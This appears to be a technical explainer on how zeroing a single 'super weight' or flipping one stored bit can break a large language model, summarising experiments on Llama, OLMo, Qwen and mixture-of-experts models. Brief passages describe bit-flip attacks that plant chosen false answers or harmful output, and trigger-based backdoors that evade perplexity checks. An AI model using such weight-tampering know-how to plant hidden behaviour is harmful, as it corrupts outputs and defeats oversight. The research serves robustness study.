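# Single-Weight and Bit-Flip Changes with Outsized Effects on Neural Networks

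## Weights, stored bits and the meaning of a small change

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which are stored in a file and together determine what the network computes. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. It writes by using those probabilities to choose a word, adding the word to the text and repeating the process (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). These models commonly have several billion weights.

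Nearly every weight matters very little on its own, as one would expect when a model has so many. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, cite earlier work in which researchers could delete 30 to 50% of a model's weights without retraining it. However, when Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero, the model produced gibberish. When they kept that weight and zeroed 7,000 other very large ones, some of them larger than it, average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell by less than one percentage point. They called a weight with such a large effect a super weight.

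A computer stores each weight as a row of binary digits, or bits. An even smaller change is a bit flip, which turns one of these bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) found bits in the model Llama-2-7B that, when flipped alone, made the model answer more than half of 1,140 test questions with the same output.

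Whether these changes are small depends on what we measure. Where a weight sits in a language model and how a computer stores it help explain why.

### One token through one layer

The language models in these experiments are transformers, the standard design since 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call this vector, as it passes up through the model's layers, the residual stream. Each entry in the vector is a channel. The original transformer had 512 channels per token, and a model like Llama-7B has a few thousand. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, rather than overwriting what earlier layers added. Models have from 12 to 96 such layers, and sometimes more.

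Inside a layer, the vector x of one token goes through two rounds:

u = x + Attention(Norm(x))

h = u + FeedForward(Norm(u))

and h is what the next layer receives.

Norm stands for normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a range that suits training. In the textbook version, the layer subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the result by learned constants. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) mentions a common alternative, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. In both versions the divisor depends on all the entries, so one enormous entry makes all the others small.

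Attention is the only step that brings in information from other tokens. The layer multiplies each normalised vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the tokens before it, converts the scores into shares that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a sentence about a chicken that didn't cross the road because it was too tired. At the token "it", large shares go to "chicken" and "road".

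The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's weights, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. In the simplest form, one matrix expands the vector (from 512 entries to 2,048 in the original transformer), a function sets the negative entries to zero, and a second matrix returns the vector to its original length. The Llama models and many others use a gated form, in which two matrices, the gate projection and the up-projection, each expand the vector. The block passes the gate projection's output through a non-linear function and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by the up-projection's output. A third matrix, the down-projection, shrinks the product, and the block adds it to the residual stream.

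It is worth being exact about what one weight in a down-projection does. Write z for the expanded vector and y for the block's output. Then

y_j = W_j1·z_1 + W_j2·z_2 + W_j3·z_3 + …

The weight W_jk only multiplies the kth entry of z, and the product is added to channel j of the output. In Llama-7B, this product is one of 11,008 terms in the sum for that channel. But the weight is applied to every token of every text, and its contribution stays in the stream for all later layers to use.

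The model normalises the last layer's output vector once more. A final matrix then turns the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

The numbers x, u, z, y and h are activations, which the network computes anew for each input while the weights stay fixed. Jurafsky and Martin make the same distinction when they discuss prompting. A prompt changes only the context and the activations, whereas a changed weight affects how the network processes every later prompt until someone restores the old value.

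### Perplexity and accuracy

Researchers mostly measure damage to a language model in two ways. The first is perplexity. Take a text of N tokens that people wrote, let the model assign a probability p_i to each actual token given the ones before it, and compute

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p_i ).

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the right tokens. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen at random among four tokens. Lower perplexity is better. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Wang and colleagues measured 8.43 for an undamaged Llama-2-7B, 8.95 for Mistral-7B and 13.58 for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would score 50,000. Perplexity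 has no upper limit, because a model that strongly favors wrong tokens can give the right ones probabilities far below 1/50,000.

The other measure is accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which has to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from guessing. That is about 25% with four options and 50% with two, so a model that scores 27% on a four-option test has lost almost all the ability the test can detect.

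Chance level also makes it harder to compare models. Wang and colleagues report losses as a share of the original accuracy, and guessing on their four-option questions gives 25%. Falling to that level is a 47% loss for Llama-2-7B, which starts at 47.1%, but a 61% loss for Mistral-7B, which starts at 64.1%.

A small change to a model can ruin its perplexity while lowering its accuracy much less. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two weights in each of two sizes of the open model OLMo. In the 1-billion-weight version, perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951, and accuracy on a set of four-option science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%. In the 7-billion-weight version, perplexity rose about as high, from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The scoring method explains the difference, because the model doesn't have to write an answer. The experimenters take whichever of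 the four options has the lowest perplexity, and a badly broken model can still rank the options in roughly the right order. Perplexity is therefore the better guide to whether a model can still produce text, and a modest drop in accuracy is weak evidence that a change did little harm.

### How a computer stores a weight

Most weights start out as floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. The 32-bit format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. If s is the sign bit, E the exponent field read as a whole number from 0 to 255, and f the fraction, the value is

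(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + f).

The number 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so s is 0, E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and f is 0.5. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.75. Flipping the lowest exponent bit raises E to 127 and doubles the value to 1.5. Flipping the highest exponent bit raises E to 254 and the value to 1.5 × 2¹²⁷, or about 2.6 × 10³⁸. Flipping the last fraction bit changes f by 2⁻²³, which the exponent halves, so the value changes by about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The largest of these changes is more than 10⁴⁵ times the smallest.

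Flipping the highest exponent bit can change a weight far more than flipping any other bit. This bit is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2, which includes nearly all the weights of a typical language model. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸, unless the magnitude is from 1 up to 2. In that case the exponent field becomes all ones, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number", an error value that spreads through any sum it enters. The other exponent bits of 0.75 are mostly 1 already, and flipping one of those to 0 makes the number smaller, at worst practically zero.

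Language models more often use 16-bit formats, which take half the memory of 32-bit ones. One of these, bfloat16, keeps all eight exponent bits and cuts the fraction to seven bits, so the same flip still turns 0.75 into 2.6 × 10³⁸. The older half-precision format has only five exponent bits and a maximum value of 65,504. There the flip turns 0.75 into 49,152, which is still extremely large for a weight.

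Integer storage behaves differently. Quantisation means storing weights or activations in fewer bits, usually as small integers that share one multiplier. In the 8-bit scheme of Wang and colleagues, the multiplier, or step, is a matrix's largest absolute value divided by 127. The computer divides each weight by the step, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores the result. To use the weight, it multiplies the stored number by the step. The eight bits use two's complement, the usual convention for signed integers, in which the top bit counts as −128 and the rest as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

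Suppose the step is 0.01 and the stored integer is 5, or 00000101, so the weight is 0.05. Flipping the sign bit subtracts 128, which changes the integer to −123 and the weight to −1.23. Flipping the lowest bit instead changes the integer to 4 and the weight to 0.04.

| Stored weight | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 as a 32-bit float | sign | −0.75 |
| | highest exponent bit | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |
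| | lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
| | highest fraction bit | 0.5 |
| | last fraction bit | 0.75 plus about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.05 as the 8-bit integer 5, step 0.01 | sign | −1.23 |
| | next-highest bit | 0.69 |
| | lowest bit | 0.04 |

No flip in the integer can do much worse than the one to −1.23. The bits are worth at most 128 steps, and a step is 1/127 of the largest weight in the matrix, so a single flip moves a weight by at most 128/127 of that largest weight, which is to say by about its size. Nor can the new value lie outside the range from −128 to 127 steps. With four bits the arithmetic is similar: the sign bit is worth 8 steps of 1/7 each, and the bound is 8/7 of the largest weight. Floating point offers no comparable limit. (The bound assumes an intact step. Software commonly stores the step itself as a floating-point number, and an error there would rescale every weight that shares it.)

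The bound comes with a loss of precision, which a few very large weights can make severe. If the largest weight in a matrix is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and a weight of 0.004 rounds to zero. If the largest were 0.127, the step would be 0.001, and the same small weight would be stored as 4 steps. Yu and colleagues describe this as the main difficulty in quantising language models, because outliers enlarge the step and the ordinary weights then round to only a few distinct values. One common remedy is to give each block of 64 or 128 weights its own step, which requires storing many more steps.

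A bit flip can do serious harm even when the storage format limits how large the weight can become. Wang and colleagues used this kind of 8-bit storage, so none of their flips could send a weight beyond the ordinary range of its matrix. They took 64 bits of Llama-2-7B that one search method had selected and flipped them one at a time, and perplexity went above 1,000 in 61 of the 64 cases. These results are weak evidence about a typical bit, since the method looks for damaging ones, and the 64 bits that another method picked all left perplexity below 100. Still, a flip that changes 0.05 to −1.23 creates a weight about as large as the largest one in the matrix where training had put a small one, and that is sometimes enough to do serious damage.

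### Four ways to measure a change

"Small" can now mean at least four things, and they come apart.

One can measure the size of a change by counting either the weights or the bits that changed, and the two counts can differ. Setting a weight of 1.9 to zero changes one weight, but if that weight is stored in bfloat16, 12 of its 16 bits change. Flipping one exponent bit also changes one weight, but only one bit.

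One can instead ask how far the model has moved. Think of all the weights as the coordinates of a point, and take the ordinary straight-line distance between the old point and the new one. An invented example gives a feeling for the scale. Suppose a model has 6.7 billion weights with a typical size of 0.02. The distance of the whole model from zero, its norm, is the square root of the sum of the squares:

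0.02 × √6,700,000,000 ≈ 1,640.

Removing a single weight of size 1.9, nearly a hundred times the typical size, moves the model by 1.9, or about 0.12% of its norm. Changing every weight by 1% of its own size moves the model by about 16, more than eight times as far. Such spread-out changes are routine. When Yu and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of Llama-7B to eight bits by the simplest method, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 5.83, a difference that few readers of its output would notice.

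By this measure, flipping a weight's top exponent bit is a very large change. If one weight of the invented model is 0.75 and its highest exponent bit flips, the model moves by 2.6 × 10³⁸, about 10³⁵ times its entire norm. The resulting failure doesn't show that language models are delicate, because a number that large would break almost any long calculation. Removing a super weight is puzzling because the change is tiny by distance as well as by count. This is also why flips in integer formats reveal more about the network than flips in floating-point formats.

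The change in the model's behavior usually matters most, and none of the other three measures determines it. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity. Let P be the model's probabilities for the next token before a flip and Q the probabilities after it. For one input, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of Q × ln(Q/P), which they average over many inputs. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and about 0.51 if the model goes from a 90% to 10% split between two words to an even split.

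The distance a change moves the weights is a poor predictor of its effect on behaviour, even between changes that look alike. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two of the largest down-projection weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the top weights have a size of about 1.20, and perplexity stayed at 12.21. The largest weights in OLMo-1B are only about 0.83, yet zeroing two weights there was a smaller change that raised perplexity to 47,951. They chose the Qwen weights for their size alone, but took the OLMo weights from a list that Yu and colleagues had compiled by looking for abnormal activations. Size does not seem to be what makes a weight decisive, though the test does not rule out a decisive weight elsewhere in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

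A small drop in accuracy can also hide a change in behaviour. Wang and colleagues used another search method on Llama-2-7B. For at least 14 of the search's 64 bits, a single flip made the model give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions, while accuracy fell by less than a tenth of its original value. Someone who looked only at the score would have thought the model nearly unharmed, though reading twenty answers in a row would have raised doubts.

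### Collapse, fluent error and hidden behaviour

The damage itself takes several forms, which differ in how soon anyone would notice.

A collapsed model has lost its general ability to produce text. It outputs gibberish, a run of line breaks, or the same word repeatedly. Its perplexity rises by orders of magnitude, and the failure is obvious from the first prompt. The super-weight experiments produce this effect, and so do many of the bit-flip experiments, which are often designed to cause untargeted damage, meaning a general loss of performance rather than a particular wrong output. Some cases are borderline, such as a model that answers "A" to most questions but otherwise looks healthy.

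In other cases the model still writes good sentences but gets things wrong. For example, *TFL* (2026) uses bit flips to make a language model give particular false answers that an attacker has chosen, with little loss of performance elsewhere. Perplexity is nearly useless for detecting this, because it averages over a whole body of ordinary text, which the model still predicts well. To notice the errors, someone would have to ask the model about the affected facts and know the right answers.

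Yan and colleagues divide such failures into factual errors, weaker reasoning and harmful content, and report that one flipped bit can cause any of them. Their figures suggest that these categories overlap, because the flips they class as producing harmful content also lowered average accuracy to 0.052, compared with 0.573 after flips of randomly chosen bits. A model with accuracy that low has suffered general damage, so the result is poor evidence that a single bit can change which content a model will produce without impairing its other abilities.

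The hardest behaviour to notice appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. Such hidden behaviour is usually called a backdoor. On every other input the model behaves as it did before, or very nearly, so averages barely change. Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, and on those prompts the divergence between old and new outputs is 10, an enormous value. Those prompts add only 0.00001 to the average over all prompts. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles would not change unless one of the articles contained the trigger.

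## Super weights: what removing one number does

Yu and colleagues ran their main experiment on Llama-7B, a model with about 6.7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. They set only its super weight to zero, then gave the model seven standard zero-shot tests, meaning tests with no worked examples in the prompt. They also measured its perplexity on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-2 and web pages from C4. For comparison, they kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 other weights with the largest magnitudes.

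| Llama-7B | Score from guessing | Intact | Super weight zeroed | 7,000 others zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | about 0 | 73.51 | 0.52 | 69.88 |
| SciQ | 25 | 94.60 | 39.40 | 94.40 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 75.29 | 39.60 | 74.83 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 41.81 | 19.80 | 41.47 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 56.93 | 30.68 | 56.35 |
| PIQA | 50 | 78.67 | 59.90 | 78.51 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 70.01 | 56.12 | 69.14 |
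| Average accuracy | about 29 | 70.11 | 35.14 | 69.22 |
| Perplexity, WikiText-2 | | 5.67 | 1,211 | 6.08 |
| Perplexity, C4 | | 7.08 | 764 | 7.57 |

Average accuracy fell to 35.14%, which the paper's introduction describes as effectively zero. Guessing would score about 29% on this mixture of tests, so the damaged model kept only about a sixth of its margin over chance. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage and is the only test without a list of options, accuracy fell from nearly 75% to about 0.5%.

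Llama-7B's perplexity rose about 214-fold on WikiText-2 and about 108-fold on C4, a little over two orders of magnitude. The abstract gives the increase as three orders of magnitude, or 1,000-fold, and Apple, where most of the team worked, repeats that figure in its summary of the research. The damaged model still did better than a uniform guess over Llama's vocabulary, which would score 32,000.

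Removing the super weight lowered accuracy by 34.97 points. Removing the 7,000 other weights, some of them larger, lowered it by a total of 0.89 points, so size alone doesn't explain the super weight's effect.

### What the damaged model writes

*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a post for the company Ceramic, shows how removing the super weight from Llama-7B changes its output. Asked to name a favourite condiment, the intact model answers mustard. Without the super weight, it prints a short run of punctuation marks with stray Greek and Chinese characters.

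Yu and colleagues averaged the model's next-token probabilities over 500 prompts, with and without the super weight. Removing it roughly doubled the probability of "the", and raised that of the full stop fivefold and that of the comma tenfold. These are stopwords, very common words and marks that carry little meaning by themselves. Meaningful words became less likely. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, but after the removal the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

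Yu and colleagues conclude that the super weight suppresses stopwords. Their example suggests that removing it also makes the model's predictions less certain. If the most likely token has a probability of only 9%, at least eleven others must share the rest, and random sampling from such a flat distribution will often produce an odd token. That may be why the condiment answer is a run of stray symbols rather than repeated "the".

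"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" also tests multiplying the super weight by factors of up to 3. In each model, some factor improved average accuracy slightly: from 70.12 to 70.51 in Llama-7B, from 72.39 to 72.49 in Llama-13B, from 75.27 to 75.33 in Llama-30B and from 74.05 to 74.09 in Mistral-7B. The paper selects each model's best factor by its score on these same tests, which would produce a small gain even if scaling did nothing useful. The largest gain, from 66.19 to 67.54, came in a version of Llama-7B with weights rounded to four bits in large blocks. Moderately increasing the super weight does not harm the model, even though removing it ruins the model.

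### How many there are, and where

Yu and colleagues list super weights for nine models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi families. Most have between one and three, but OLMo-7B has four and Phi-3-mini has six. All of them are in down-projections, and nearly all are in the first few layers, though one of OLMo-7B's is about three-quarters of the way up. In every model with more than one, except Phi-3-mini, all the super weights write to the same channel of the residual stream.

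Yu and colleagues find super weights by looking for activation spikes, the abnormally large activations that appear where a super weight acts, and they considered one prompt enough to see them. Subramanian and colleagues checked this by running 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B. Nine positions produced the largest spikes for every passage, and another 49 did so only for some. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for that model. A spike therefore identifies a candidate, and researchers have to remove the weight to find out whether the model depends on it.

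Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, doesn't seem to move super weights. Yu and colleagues found them in the same places in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B before and after tuning. This is only two models, but later work on other kinds of model suggests the same conclusion.

### A use in quantisation

The most practical result is a compression method that keeps one giant value from enlarging the quantisation step. Yu and colleagues remove the value before rounding and restore it afterwards in 16 bits. For activations, they replace the largest one with the median, round everything to eight bits and then restore the original value. For weights, they cap all the unusually large ones, round to four bits and restore only the super weight. Sharing one step across a larger block of weights makes the file smaller but lowers accuracy, and this method reduced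 that loss.

The benefit of protecting the giant activation varies widely between models. In OLMo-7B, plain eight-bit rounding raised perplexity from 7.51 to 8.70, and protecting the activation brought it back down to 7.80. In Llama-7B, the same method gave three-quarters of the improvement of SmoothQuant, a more elaborate method that needs sample data to set its scales. It lowered perplexity only from 5.32 to 5.31 in Mistral-7B and from 5.58 to 5.57 in Llama-2-7B. Yet Mistral-7B fails completely without its super weight, so a model can evidently depend on one number that hardly interferes with rounding the rest. Yu and colleagues suspect that Mistral's normalisation layers have learned to shrink the giant activation before it does much harm to the rounding.

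They also found that two earlier compression methods already protect the super weight, although neither singles it out. AWQ multiplies the super weight of Llama-7B by 12 before rounding. SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05% of weights in 16 bits, and these always include the super weights. The SqueezeLLM result is weak support, because 0.05% of Llama-7B is more than three million weights.

### Five collapses and five null results

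Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removal experiment on ten models in 2026. Their results divide evenly.

| Model | How they chose the weights | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | activation spikes | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | activation spikes | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | activation spikes | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
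| Mistral-7B | activation spikes | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | activation spikes | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | size | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | size | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | size | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | size | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
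| Gemma-2-9B-it | size | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The five collapses are strong confirmation because a second team, with its own code and test set-up, saw perplexity rise by a factor of several hundred in Phi-3-mini, by several thousand in the OLMo models, and to infinity in the other two. Perplexity becomes infinite if the computer rounds the probability of even one correct token to zero. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed only two of the four super weights listed for OLMo-7B, which may be one reason its accuracy held up better than the others'. They also credit Yu and colleagues with the positions for Llama-3-8B, although that model isn't among the nine in the published list.

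The five null results are much weaker evidence because the researchers chose those weights by size, not by activation spikes. Size is a poor guide, since zeroing only the largest weight in Llama-7B would have missed its super weight. These tests therefore can't support the abstract's claim that not all language models show this damage.

There is direct contrary evidence for one of the five, Llama-3.2-1B. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) used activation spikes to search the model for super weights and found four candidates. When they removed these, the model answered a simple equation by repeating a few meaningless syllables. Removing random weights had no such effect. They print a sample answer rather than a perplexity, and their labels leave it slightly unclear what they zeroed. All four weights multiply the same entry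 of the expanded vector, so if they zeroed that entry instead of the individual weights, they cancelled 2,048 weights rather than four.

They ran the same test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and it also began repeating fragments. One of the two weights they removed is the one Yu and colleagues had listed for Llama-2-7B, from which LLaVA-1.5 descends. That weight kept its role through two rounds of further training, the second of which taught the model to handle images.

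Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, removed neurons instead of single weights. They define a neuron as a single entry in a layer's activations, and each entry involves thousands of weights. In each of the 21 models they studied, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, removing a set of 3 to 45 neurons together raised perplexity at least tenfold. Nearly all of the damage came from neurons in down-projections. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, one of the 21 models, silencing 11 neurons raised perplexity from 12.37 to about 400, whereas zeroing the two largest weights had done nothing.

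So that model does depend on something very small, though perhaps not on a single weight. In two Llama-3.2 models, Qin and colleagues silenced every combination of the four critical neurons. The smaller model's perplexity rose from 17.9 to at most 18.5 with any one neuron silenced, at most 24.9 with any three silenced, and nearly 1.6 million with all four silenced.

Su and colleagues had found four weights in the base version of the same model, each of which writes to a different channel. The matching number may be a coincidence. If the two teams did find the same weights, Llama-3.2-1B has no super weight in the strict sense, only a group of four in which any one can compensate for the loss of the others. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. It is also unclear whether removing one weight is enough in Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B, because Subramanian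 and colleagues removed six and three weights at once, respectively. Llama-7B and Mistral-7B remain the clearest cases where one weight is enough.

Size was a poor guide to a weight's importance in newer models too. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, scored each weight by multiplying its value by the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight. In Llama-3.2-3B, another of the five null models, zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores brought performance on most tests of coding, mathematics and common sense close to zero. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size alone or by slope alone reduced performance far less.

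They saw similar failures in Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, both from 2025. Some of the damaged outputs were loops, such as one name repeated endlessly. Others were fluent but wrong. In a problem where a boy and his three siblings share $20, one damaged model divided the money by three instead of four. This is probably a different weakness from the one Yu and colleagues found, because causing it takes changes to thousands of weights, and most of the weights that Datta and colleagues zeroed are in the last layers, whereas super weights are mostly near the start.

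### Mixture-of-experts models

All the models Yu and colleagues list are dense, meaning every token passes through every weight matrix. Many of the largest recent models use a mixture of experts instead. Each layer has many smaller feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small network called the router sends each token to a few of them. A single weight might not matter as much in these models, since most tokens never reach any given expert.

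Su and colleagues traced the abnormally large activations in such models to a handful of experts, which they call super experts. They then made the models skip these experts and measured the damage.

| Model | Super experts | WikiText-2 perplexity | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 70.22 → 55.00 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 60.27 → 43.90 |
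| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 67.84 → 49.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 → 5.18 | 75.64 → 1.81 |

Skipping the same number of randomly chosen experts changed almost nothing; in Qwen3-30B-A3B, perplexity rose from 8.70 to 8.71. Four versions of that model from different stages of training had the same three super experts, which agrees with what Yu and colleagues saw in their two instruction-tuned models.

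The average for DeepSeek-R1 comes from harder tests than those used for the other models, in which it must write long solutions in mathematics, science and programming. Its score in a mathematics competition fell from 79% of the problems solved to none. When Su and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in reasoning mode on similar tests, its average fell from 69.37 to 4.02. The damaged models mostly repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

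In DeepSeek-R1, perplexity rose by only about half, which would have given little warning of this. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token when all the preceding text is correct. When a model writes a solution, it continues from its own output, so one bad token makes the next more likely to be bad. Over thousands of tokens, a weakness that raises perplexity only modestly can therefore become total failure.

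The DeepSeek-R1 comparison between super experts and randomly selected experts is also less even than it looks. Five of the model's ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. Random selection will mostly pick ordinary experts, which process only a fraction of the tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral have no shared experts, so their results don't have this problem.

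Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B holds about 4.7 million weights, so Su and colleagues also tried removing just one weight from each of the model's three super experts. Given the same simple equation as before, the model started sensibly but then got stuck, repeatedly correcting itself in the same few words.

Wesel ran a broader but brief test of single weights for Ceramic. All four mixture-of-experts models in the test showed activation spikes, which Wesel used to identify candidate weights. After Wesel set these weights to zero, three of the models still wrote coherent text. Only Qwen3's text broke down, and its decisive weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Some spikes appeared with one particular prompt but vanished in the average over 100 varied prompts, so using a single prompt had produced false candidates.

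The three surviving models may still have super weights that this search missed. After Wesel removed the candidates, these models still had large spikes that the search could not trace to any weight.

Even the broken Qwen3 model scored above chance on 570 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination. As with OLMo-7B, this is probably because the scoring program compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Suppose a damaged model puts 99.9% of its probability on an asterisk, 0.04% on B, and less than that on each of the other letters. It will almost never write B, but the program records B as its answer, and the model gets the point if B is right. Some of the computation that leads to the right answer has survived, though the model can no longer output that answer. On LAMBADA, where Llama-7B lost almost all of its accuracy, the right word has to be more probable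 than everything else in the vocabulary.

Su and colleagues and Wesel disagree about how removing super weights affects when a model stops writing. In Llama-3.2-1B, Su and colleagues found that the internal features most closely tied to the super weights respond strongly to the marker that ends a text. They infer that a model without these weights can't tell when to stop, which would explain the endless loops. In Qwen3, Wesel found that removing the super weights made the end marker more likely, and at ordinary settings the model often ended its message at once. To get longer samples, Wesel raised the sampling temperature to 2.0, which flattens the probabilities and may make the printed text look worse than the damage alone would. Differences in prompts and settings may explain the conflicting results.

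Wesel's explanation for why only Qwen3 broke is based on load balancing, a penalty during training that stops the router from sending too many tokens to a few experts. Most developers compute the penalty over small batches of text, which forces an even spread nearly all the time. Qwen3's developers computed it over much larger batches, so individual experts could specialise more, and a specialised expert may be harder to replace. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Wesel says a proper test would require training large models both ways, at great expense. Only one of the four models failed, and they differ in many other respects, including the optimiser used to train at least one of them, so almost any peculiarity of Qwen3 could explain the failure equally well.

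The explanation also assumes that a model can do without the experts its router rarely uses. Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*. They adapted OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B to a task through their prompts, then removed experts, and found that the adapted models relied on some experts that the router rarely used.

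## Why one weight can matter so much

A super weight acts mainly by helping to produce one activation that is hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical ones. This activation usually appears on the first token and always in the same channel. Researchers call such a value a massive activation, and Yu and colleagues call it a super activation when it comes from a super weight. In almost every layer, later tokens draw on the token that carries it, so one multiplication near the start of the network can affect a whole text.

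### How the large value arises

In the Llama models, the gate's non-linear function is SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The block multiplies the result by the up-projection's output, and the down-projection sums the products. Write X_ik for the kth entry of token i's expanded vector. The sum for channel j is then

Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik · W_jk.

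Some invented numbers show how one term can dominate this sum. Suppose that for an ordinary entry both projections give about 0.3. SiLU turns 0.3 into 0.17, and the product is about 0.05. For one entry of the first token, both projections give 20, and the product is 400. Let the ordinary weights have a size of 0.02 and the super weight a size of 1.5. Then

the super weight's term = 400 × 1.5 = 600

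the other 11,007 terms together ≈ 0.05 × 0.02 × √11,007 ≈ 0.1.

The square root appears because the ordinary terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel. Zeroing the super weight reduces the output from 600 to about 0.1, while zeroing any other weight in the sum changes the output by about 0.001. A weight of 2.0 contributes only 0.1 if it multiplies an ordinary entry, so size alone isn't enough to identify the decisive weight.

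The entry of 400 is also multiplied by one weight for each of the other channels. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that most of these weights in Llama-2-7B were near zero and a few were large. The huge value therefore has a large effect on only a few channels.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed the largest activations through several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-2-7B, the massive activation appears in the second of 32 layers and remains nearly constant until the second-to-last, where a feed-forward block adds a value of similar size and opposite sign. The values that the layers in between add to the same channels are 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

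Almost any token will develop a massive activation if it comes first. Sun and colleagues tried all 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary in first position, and 31,887 developed one. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention amounts to multiplying its vector by the same fixed matrix in every text. This turns the vector towards the direction that the feed-forward block amplifies. Full stops and line breaks can develop massive activations in other positions because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

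### How one token comes to affect the others

The next layer normalises the token's vector before using it. Suppose the vector has 4,096 channels, with 600 in one of them and values of size 1 in the rest. RMSNorm divides every entry by the root mean square,

√((600² + 4,095 × 1²) / 4,096) ≈ 9.4.

The large entry becomes 64 and the others shrink to about 0.1. Two tokens that share the large entry but have nothing else in common then have a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and about 0 means they are unrelated. Sun and colleagues saw this in Llama-2-7B, where tokens that differed before the early feed-forward block had similarities close to 1 after it.

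Because keys come from the normalised vectors, the key of such a token is nearly the same in every text. Each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, and in many heads the queries of other tokens match this key better than any other. Suppose a query scores 5 against the first token's key and 0 against the keys of 100 other tokens. The softmax function then gives the first token e⁵ / (e⁵ + 100), or about 60%, of the attention. A token that receives this much attention despite having little meaning is called an attention sink.

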